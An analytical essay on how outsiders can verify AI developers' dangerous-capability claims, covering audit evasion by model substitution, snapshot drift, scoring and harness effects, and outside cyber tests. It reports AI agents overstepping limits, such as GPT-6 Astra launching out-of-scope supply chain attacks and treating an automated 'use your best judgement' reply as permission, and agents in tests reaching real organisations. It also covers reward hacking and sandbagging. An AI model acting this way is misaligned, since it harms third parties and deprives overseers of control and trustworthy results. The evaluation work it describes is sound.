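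With little effort, a developer could give an outsider a way to check whether a later rerun uses the same snapshot. On the day of the test, the developer could save a few hundred ordinary completions from the snapshot and hand them to the outsider, who could later compare them with completions from the rerun model. The outsider would still have to trust that the saved completions came from the tested snapshot, but the developer could no longer change them to suit a later dispute.

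### What an uncooperative provider can hide

Gao and colleagues assumed that the provider doesn't try to evade the audit. Cai and colleagues examined ways a provider might do so, for instance by sending some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a substitute. On the larger Llama models, the test did no better than chance when a quantized version answered 20 per cent of the requests. On smaller models, its power usually stayed close to 5 per cent even when the quantized version answered every request, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues reported.

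Other methods were no better at detecting quantization. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time, no better than chance, although earlier work had reached about 98 per cent accuracy in telling entirely different models apart. Asking the model its name revealed at most its family, and a provider can change the answer with a single line in the system prompt. Benchmark scores barely differed. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8 per cent, while the quantized version did slightly better on a set of hard science questions.

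That last result is partly reassuring for a capability claim, because if a compressed copy scores the same as the original, an outsider who reruns the test on the copy learns much the same thing about what the model can do. Substituting a substantially weaker model would distort a rerun far more, but is also easier to detect.

Small substitutions are hard to detect because honest services also differ from one another, and a test loose enough to allow for those differences may also miss a little cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that are improbable for the claimed model at any temperature. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services offering two public models. When a substitute model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These results are much better than the 2025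 results for mixing, but the method again requires the claimed model's weights or something equivalent for comparison.

Cai and colleagues also describe how a provider can recognise the questions in a well-known test and send them to one model while sending everyone else's requests to another. Reruns are especially exposed to this tactic because the developer wrote the questions, or at least has a copy. These studies are mainly about providers that want to save money, and they offer no evidence that a developer has rigged a rerun. But a developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could use the same tactic, and comparing text statistically wouldn't reveal it, since the auditor's ordinary prompts would go to the genuine model. Secure hardware that attests to what it has loaded could settle more directly whether the genuine model took the test, but the provider would have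 to install it.

### Drift and retired snapshots

The model behind a product name can change without any deception. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared versions of GPT-4 from different months of the same year and found that they behaved differently on the same tasks. Some readers took the paper to prove that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not a change in capability.

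In the crossword test, for example, suppose an update makes the model put a friendly sentence before each answer, and the scoring program rejects anything except a bare grid. The score falls to zero, although the model solves as many clues as before. Anyone reading the transcripts would notice this immediately, but someone who sees only the two scores might conclude that the developer had removed the capability, or that the first result was false.

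Developers reduce the problem when they give snapshots dated names and keep them available. An outsider can then request the March snapshot instead of whichever model the product name currently refers to. If the developer offers no dated name, the outsider can apply Gao and colleagues' method to samples from the same service at two different times to see whether the output distribution has changed, provided someone collected the earlier sample.

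Eventually the developer withdraws the snapshot, and nobody outside the company can rerun anything on it. When METR introduced a new version of its main test in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, while others needed too much work on the harness or had never been close to the frontier. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 snapshot and o1-preview shortly before OpenAI withdrew them, but only with its old software. There is now no public way to check whether that software distorted the two results.

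A developer may well keep the weights of a withdrawn model and could reopen access for a rerun. Until it does, the only evidence about that snapshot is what people recorded while they had access.

### When the tested snapshot is not the released one

Even when no model has been withdrawn, an outsider may lack access to the original snapshot because the developer never released it. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 reported dangerous-capability results for a near-final version of the model. OpenAI judged that these results also applied to the released version because the later changes were small. That may have been right, but checking it requires measuring whether the changes affected dangerous capabilities, and an outsider with only the released model cannot repeat the test on the earlier one.

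OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, shows how much a preview and the public version can differ. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview in December 2024 and the public model the following April. The tester and the semi-private question set were the same both times, which rules out two of the usual explanations for a gap.

| | Preview, December 2024 | Public model, April 2025 |
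|---|---|---|
| Lower setting tested | 76% | 41% |
| Higher setting tested | 88% | 53% |

The settings are not equivalent, so the rows show the range of scores, not matched pairs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computing per question. OpenAI had also included 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but had not trained the public model directly on it.

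Missing answers don't explain the difference. At the higher setting, the public model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other 7 wrong. If it had got all 7 right, its score would have been 60 per cent, still well short of 76.

ARC Prize also tried a still higher setting, at which the public model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize declined to treat that figure as a score because the puzzles the model answered quickly were mostly the easier ones. Since 82 per cent is close to the preview's 88, an outsider who counted only completed attempts could have announced a successful confirmation.

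The same model, o3, had a better-known discrepancy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of them, when most rival models solved about 2 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch published its own result for the public o3 on 18 April 2025, which was about 10 per cent.

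Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the benchmark's 2024 version and Epoch used the 290 in its 2025 version, the interval for the difference is roughly 15 ± 7 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more compute, or that the different selection of problems may have mattered. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had changed the released model to make it cheaper and more useful. Because the snapshot, harness, compute budget and questions are all uncertain, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap.

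OpenAI's December results included both the higher score and a lower one that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana pointed out. Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, noticed that the announcements of both o3 and the smaller o3-mini contained one score of 10 per cent or less and another of 25 per cent or more. He didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores, and was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. So Epoch's test probably confirmed the lower claim, but it neither confirmed nor refuted the higher one, which had made the headlines.

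The o3-mini results suggest caution about attributing the whole o3 gap to the unreleased snapshot. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32 per cent for o3-mini at high reasoning effort with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11 per cent with its own harness. This gap is even larger than the one for o3, and the harness is an obvious possible cause.

Rerunning the same questions also leaves some errors in place, as FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a set that Epoch holds back. An outsider who reruns the shared problems can't rule out that they influenced the model's development. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Rerunning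 the old version would have repeated many of those errors.

The published score that a rerun is meant to confirm can itself change. Fortune (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The page listed a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at 87.8 per cent on one measure in the early afternoon, 78 per cent about three hours later and 83 per cent the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies evaluations before publication and that changes between draft and final versions are normal. Correcting errors is better than leaving them in place, but a rerun that got 80 per cent would have been below or above the published score depending on when someone checked the page. A developer can avoid this confusion by publishing a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

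### How much the harness and budget matter

When several teams run the same test, they must decide how much of the set-up to share. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they always mark answers with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. Identical prompts suit a controlled comparison, but a prompt that works badly on a particular model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

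The network's members have run joint exercises to work through such problems. The first, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B. Meta publishes that model's weights, so participants could establish which model they were testing. Such an exercise therefore can't show whether outsiders could do the same with a closed model.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the case of a dangerous-capability claim about a closed model. It measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work in virology, and its makers keep the questions off the open web while letting developers use them. The makers can test a model through its public service, and the developer can run the same questions in-house. If the two scores agree, misreporting is less likely. If they differ, the developer may have used an earlier snapshot, switched off safeguards that make the public model refuse, or left out questions that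 need images. Readers can interpret the gap only if both teams report which snapshot, safeguards and questions they used.

Harness and budget can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5's results with condensed context and AISI's gain of up to 59 per cent from a tenfold larger token budget both came from changing the set-up while the test stayed the same. OpenAI concludes from this that a fixed harness is right for ranking models, but that a claim about what a model can do requires the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build. It now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, so that nobody judges its models only by a bare-bones interface. That seems a sensible minimum, although if all evaluators depended on the developer's harness, its faults would affect all their results.

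METR's change of method in January 2026 makes the harness effect unusually easy to see, because METR changed its tasks and its software separately on some models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it predicts the model will complete half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate rose from 289 minutes to 320 after METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, revised 53 of the old ones, and moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used system from AISI.

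METR also ran five models on the original tasks with both systems, which isolates the effect of the software apart from random variation:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 therefore fell by 7 per cent with the new software and rose by about 19 per cent with the new tasks. The published rise of 11 per cent is the net result, so that figure alone would not have shown either change. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty, because the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 320 minutes runs from 170 to 729.

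Some of the changes in the table are probably noise. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between the two systems, and both did better on Vivaria. For o3, that difference did not persist on the enlarged suite, where its estimates were 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small share to the software. The new tasks had larger effects on some models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent, while that of a GPT-4 snapshot from November 2023 fell by 57 per cent.

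All of this happened within one organisation that had full access to its own materials. Another team would also need to copy many human decisions. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small practice set, restarts runs when the equipment fails, repairs broken tasks along the way, and has several people review suspected cheating. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. Two careful teams could handle a doubtful success differently, so a faithful rerun requires the log of these decisions as well as the tasks and the code.

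The final calculation can also be wrong. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its statistical curve, so its January estimates, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, are no longer current. An outsider who had rerun all 228 tasks in February and analyzed the results with METR's published code would have repeated the mistake.

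## Outside teams running their own tests on unreleased models

An outside team that uses its own tasks, harness and scorer does not inherit mistakes like the one METR corrected in March. This is also the most common way for outsiders to check a model before release, and the developer lends them the snapshot for a limited time.

An outside team's own test checks the developer's conclusion, such as whether the model can attack a company's network by itself, rather than the developer's score. Because the two teams share no test materials, agreement between them is usually stronger evidence than agreement from a rerun of the developer's test, although the outside team still depends on what the developer chose to tell it.

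### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. In the model's system card, Anthropic cited a large increase in capabilities and limited the model to a defensive security programme with selected partners. Part of the evidence came from real software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model found many flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. About 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had validated.

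*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had built. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

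If Mythos Preview had also stalled around step 16, as it easily could have, Anthropic's claim of a large increase would have looked doubtful, at least for attacks on networks. But the result supports only part of what Anthropic claimed. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The 3 successes also add little support to the OpenBSD claim, because finding an unknown flaw in a mature operating system is a different task from working through a chain of weaknesses in a practice network.

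Anthropic's card also cited outside testers. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the card's cyber chapter, lists a simulated corporate attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours and that no other frontier model had completed. This sounds a lot like The Last Ones. If it is the same test, the card and AISI's post report the same result and are not separate confirmations.

A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (another snapshot of the same model), which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger and warns that later versions of one model can change estimates of what the best systems can do. The warning is sensible, but the rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence for it.

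Fisher's exact test shows why. Across both checkpoints there were 20 attempts and 9 successes. If the checkpoints were equally able, every way of distributing those 9 successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely, and there are 167,960 ways. In 31,060 of them, the older checkpoint gets 3 successes or fewer, which is 18.5 per cent. Counting gaps of the same size in the other direction doubles this, so p is about 0.37. Two equally able checkpoints would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. (Telling true rates of 30 and 60 per cent apart would take about 42 attempts each, as calculated earlier.)

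The newer checkpoint also solved AISI's second range, an industrial network called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The older one had never completed it. If AISI also gave the older checkpoint ten attempts there, the difference has a p-value of about 0.21. The newer checkpoint is probably somewhat better, since it did better on both ranges, but 20 attempts are far too few to show that the success rate on the first range doubled from 30 per cent in April to 60 per cent in May. The 95 per cent intervals for those rates are 7 to 65 per cent for the older checkpoint and 26 to 88 per cent for the newer one.

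AISI's figures for other models moved a little as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. Digital Watch also puts Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent on expert-level tasks, against 73 per cent in AISI's April post. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion about danger, but because figures can shift like this, anyone citing an outside result needs to give the date, model snapshot and test version.

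### GPT-6 Astra: a conclusion that an outside test disputed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its system card, OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged roughly half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

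AISI tested Astra before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, in which a model could attack software outside the scope of its task. Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

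Chance is a less likely explanation here than with Mythos Preview. The percentages are consistent with 14 successes in 48 runs and 3 in another 48, which would give a p-value of about 0.007.

The test measured both what Astra can do and what it does when it has the opportunity. It is fairly clear evidence of capability, since completing an attack in a faithful simulation shows that the model can complete one. For behaviour, AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have noticed signs that nothing was real and acted differently as a result. AISI had also drawn on earlier incidents, which presumably steered it towards situations where models were known to misbehave, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in normal work.

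Both findings can therefore be true. Astra may cause less trouble than Sol on everyday coding but more in a hacking exercise with tempting targets nearby. If so, OpenAI's general conclusion about authorised scope was too broad. Rerunning its 54,000 tasks would not have revealed this, because they would have involved the same everyday coding.

A second outside team, the security company Irregular, tested Astra's hacking ability with its own tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from three of Irregular's test suites, one of which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This negative result is useful because the same test detected hacking ability at lower levels.

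AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) introduces a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that went through a security design review and has no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI again ran the test with the cyber safeguards off. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

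| | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve runs are enough when the result is this lopsided, because the 95 per cent interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate starts at 74 per cent.

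However, a mistake in the test network's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, so they started further inside than AISI intended. More runs would not have exposed the mistake, and another team that reran Zero Energy unchanged would also have scored near 12 out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake weakens the comparison between models less than it weakens the claim that Astra can break into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans a new version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

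The test's design also limits what the result shows. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

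### How scoring decides a result

An outside team's own decisions can change its result as much as the choice of model can. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to 6 when the team excluded reward hacking (success through shortcuts). The effect was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270, depending on the scoring.

An evaluator can do three things with a run in which the model cheated. It can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure gives the lowest estimate and assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Leaving it out is probably too generous, because a model is likely to cheat most on tasks it would otherwise fail. Counting it as a success measures whether the model can get past the scorer, which is usually a different question. (In a hacking test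 the two can blur, since breaking out of the exercise to find the answer is itself a kind of hacking.)

The gap between 11 and 270 hours looks absurd, but much of it comes from the way a time horizon works. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In one common form of such a curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are:

odds = (h ÷ t)^c

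Here h is the time horizon and c sets how steeply success falls with task length. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50 per cent chance. Suppose c is 0.7, an invented value. A model with a horizon of 11 hours completes half of all 11-hour tasks. With a horizon of 71 hours it completes 79 per cent of them, and with 270 hours it completes 90 per cent. So a scoring change that raises the success rate on long tasks from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies the horizon by about 25. By the same arithmetic, a fall from 63 to 50 per cent on six-hour tasks would cut GPT-5.4's horizon from 13 hours to 6.

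Two honest evaluators could thus test the same snapshot, see the same transcripts and publish horizons that differ by a factor of 25. A developer could therefore use the same set of runs to support either a low figure or a high one. OpenAI recommends that evaluators show which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. This takes little extra work, because the evaluator has already read the transcripts and can publish the estimate under each rule. The problem extends beyond METR. In a July 2026 post, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

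### Biological tests leave much less to read

Outside bodies also test biological capabilities, but they publish far less about these tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that CAISI had evaluated the company's models for more than a year in areas including chemical and biological capabilities. It also describes joint attempts to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

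OpenAI does not say in the post which snapshots CAISI tested for biological capability, nor does it give the number or type of tasks, the people or models used for comparison, or any score. Readers also cannot tell whether CAISI agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI gives much more detail about the cyber work in the same post, explaining that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time.

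The safeguard tests don't fill the gap, because when testers fail to get hazardous advice past a filter, they learn something about the filter but not how much the model behind it knows.

An outside result would be most useful where the developer is unsure. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the card's summary, Anthropic cites outside testing by METR to support its conclusion on automated AI research, but cites no outside testing for the biological conclusion.

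There are good reasons to keep biological tasks and answers secret, but an evaluator could publish other details without helping anyone make a weapon. These include the number of tasks, the comparison group, the state of the safeguards, the score with its uncertainty interval, and whether the evaluator agrees with the developer's decision.

### What each level of access can rule out

Access matters mostly when an evaluator finds no dangerous capability, because it determines which explanations remain besides the model lacking that capability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. The last column below is an inference from the paper.

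| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can then largely rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to a version without refusal training; reasoning traces; control over filters; the system prompt; the developer's assertions about its own results; at least 20 working days | That refusals or filters caused the low score |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | That a little extra training would bring the ability out; that the evaluator missed rare short answers by chance |
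| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activations and gradients, full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 working days | That the developer misread its own transcripts; many kinds of deliberate underperformance |

AL1 is black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reveal mainly the obvious problems, because nobody can try every input and the results depend on how well the evaluator prompts the model.

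Fine-tuning, which AL2 adds, means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. If a model fails a test but passes after brief training on similar tasks, it probably had most of the ability already, and a thief who stole the weights could train it the same way. If a model gives the correct one-token answer to a question 3 per cent of the time, an evaluator who can see token probabilities can read that figure immediately, while one who can only sample needs about 1,000 answers to measure it to within a percentage point. This method doesn't work for a 32-step attack, because far too many different paths lead to success.

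AL3 gives the evaluator access to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs, and its gradients, which show how its output would change if the weights did. Researchers have used such access on models with public weights to find harmful abilities and signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried it on a closed model. AL3 also includes the developer's full transcripts, so the evaluator can review existing records as well as run new tests.

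Two explanations remain possible at every level. The threat model may be wrong, or the snapshot that the evaluator tested may differ from the one customers later get. None of the three lists includes proof that the two snapshots are the same.

### Short access, developer advice and approval

Evaluators often get less time than they would under AL1. Anthropic gave outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week or less, as Charnock and colleagues note, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate in most cases. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a team running one attempt at a time would finish about four in a week. The team could run several at once, but if it found the router mistake on day six, it would have no time to fix it and start again. A short window therefore affects negative results most, because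 the evaluator has to stop improving its prompts and tools while the score may still be rising.

A longer window also has a drawback, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. An evaluator that starts four weeks early may test a version that nobody will use. One remedy is to repeat a small part of the test on the final version.

Safeguards that stay on during a test can make a capable model look incapable, and the effect grows with the length of the task. In an invented example, a filter has a 5 per cent chance of ending the run at each step of a 32-step attack. The chance of getting through all 32 steps is 0.95³², or 19 per cent, so a model that would otherwise succeed 60 per cent of the time succeeds 12 per cent of the time. AISI ran the Astra tests with the cyber filters off, which suits a claim about the model's capability but not a claim about what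 the public can do with the product.

OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on how to get the best performance from its models. An outside team that has a week with an unfamiliar model has strong reason to use this guidance, and any ability it finds that way is still real. But if the guidance is poor, the developer and the outside team will miss the same abilities, and the second team's failure to find them will add little evidence that they are absent. An evaluator can check for this by running part of its test with the developer's set-up and part with its own, and publishing both scores.

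Developers may also review an outside report before publication. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Some review is hard to avoid when a report relies on confidential material, and removing only trade secrets does not harm the result. If a developer blocks some alarming reports and allows every reassuring one, each reassuring report is still as reliable as the test behind it, but readers can't tell whether a missing report was blocked or no test took place. Three published reports that all find a model safe are weaker evidence if five teams tested it than if only three did. A public list of who had access, drawn up before the tests begin, would solve most of this problem.

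OpenAI also assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. That is more than most evaluators get, but METR could not check the assurance without seeing those results, so it rests on OpenAI's word and does not make METR's test any stronger.

Developers give both security and practical reasons for keeping access narrow. Charnock and colleagues list the risk that evaluators leak ways around the safeguards, work out a model's architecture from its token probabilities, or carry know-how to rival companies they also test. These security objections are strongest against AL3 and fairly weak against AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider feasible today if evaluators work through controlled interfaces and sign confidentiality agreements. Preparing special versions and supervising visitors also takes staff time, and long tests can delay a release, but these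 burdens come with any outside testing.

An incident at AISI gave developers a better argument than any of these. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted outside the permitted scope, against real people and organisations. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explained that AISI had given the agents live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the cyber filters. AISI stopped the related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

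Lending an outside team a powerful model with its filters off therefore carries a danger that a chemistry quiz does not. Keeping the tests in-house would not remove that danger. Agents from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face in July, and Claude models reached the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests. These incidents are a reason to improve containment wherever tests take place, though containment can limit what a test shows. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models could not fetch tools or look anything up. Both Astra models solved it, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and it is unclear whether Sol would have done better with a connection.

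## Rebuilding a test from its published description

A team that can't get access to a snapshot of the model can still rebuild a test from its published description, but it has to guess any details the description leaves out and often has to test a different model.

### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are real software flaws that are publicly known but that some users have not yet patched. They built an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act on the results. They reported that the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) when given each flaw's description from a public catalogue, and 1 (7 per cent) without the descriptions. GPT-3.5 and eight models with public weights exploited none.

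The 87 per cent figure is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time. A second team that made one attempt at each of the 15 flaws should therefore expect about 6 successes, and might claim to have refuted the result if it knew only the 87 per cent figure.

The paper lists the flaws, the tools and the software framework, and reports that the agent took only 91 lines of code. It identifies the model only as GPT-4, without specifying the snapshot. The researchers withheld the 1,056-token prompt because OpenAI had asked them to, but offered to share it on request. They released no code or transcripts, and they judged by hand whether each attempt had worked.

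Fang and colleagues report two figures that readers cannot reconcile with certainty without a list of results for each flaw. The first is that GPT-4 without descriptions identified the right flaw a third of the time, which is 5 out of 15. The second is that it identified 55.6 per cent of the flaws published after its knowledge cutoff. There were 11 of those, and 55.6 per cent of 11 is about 6, which is more than the 5 it identified in total. Since 5 out of 9 is 55.6 per cent, perhaps the researchers counted only the nine later flaws that GPT-4 had exploited with descriptions.

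The security researcher Chris Rohlf raised a bigger problem in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the official US database. The agent may have looked up these exploits instead of working them out. If so, GPT-4 showed that it could find and run other people's code, which is a different ability, though still useful to an attacker.

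The fall from 87 to 7 per cent is consistent with either explanation, because an agent without the description has less to reason from and also doesn't know what to search for. Giving GPT-4 the descriptions without web search would have helped to distinguish them. Rohlf tried this on one flaw and GPT-4 failed, which he attributes to the description omitting a detail that the public exploits include. The failure alone is weak evidence, since he used GPT-4 without the original agent, and even that agent failed on 60 per cent of its attempts. His explanation is stronger evidence, because if the description lacks a necessary detail, the original agent must have found it online or by trial and error.

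Copying probably can't explain the whole result, though. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so GPT-4 exploited at least 2 for which he found none.

Rohlf also thought that parts of the agent were poorly built. The researchers suggested that one of its two failures came from a detailed description written in Chinese, but when Rohlf gave GPT-4 the text, it explained the flaw in detail. The study may therefore have overstated how well GPT-4 could invent exploits and understated what a better agent could do with the model. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, was harsher, telling the technology news site The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence".

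In the paper, the researchers defend withholding the prompt as normal practice for work that attackers could misuse. Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, told Axios (*AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*) that many readers took the work as a strong statement about what agents could already do, when the aim was to show trends. That aim is more modest than the claim in the paper's title. The researchers had also run into Rohlf's difficulty. Their agent did much better than one that Phuong and colleagues had built around the same time. They guessed that the prompt made the difference, but they couldn't be sure because Phuong's team hadn't released the details.

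Even the date of the tests is uncertain. Axios reported that most were run in January 2024, but the paper gives publication dates of 31 January or later for 11 of the 15 flaws. The date matters because public exploits accumulate, so a flaw would be easier for an agent with web search to exploit in April than on the day it became public.

Later work has not settled the claim about GPT-4. *CVE-Bench* (2025) is a larger test of the same kind of ability on 40 web applications. It shares several authors with the first study, including Kang, so it isn't fully independent. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects early results from *CVE-Bench*. The best agents reached 7.0 and 12.5 per cent on the benchmark's two success measures with the vulnerability descriptions, and 8.0 and 10.0 per cent without them. These rates are far below 87 per cent, and the descriptions made almost no difference. But the vulnerabilities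 and agents were new, so the gap could come from difficulty alone. Auditors also found faults in the benchmark's original design, and estimated rates of about 29 and 57.5 per cent for the best agent before the fixes.

Kang's claim about the trend has held up much better, as AISI's 2026 tests show. But what GPT-4 could do in early 2024 remains unconfirmed, because nobody in this dispute reran the test on the 15 flaws with the original prompt and the web search off. Some readers have nevertheless treated the 87 per cent figure as settled. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats it without mentioning the five attempts or the web search.

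### Mythos Preview's discoveries, tried on other models

Anthropic disclosed more about its method when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how the company searched for unknown flaws:

1. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection.
2. They asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
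3. They started many copies of the model, each on a different file, beginning with the highest ratings. The prompt, which they paraphrase, amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability.
4. They asked another copy of the model to check each report and discard trivial ones.

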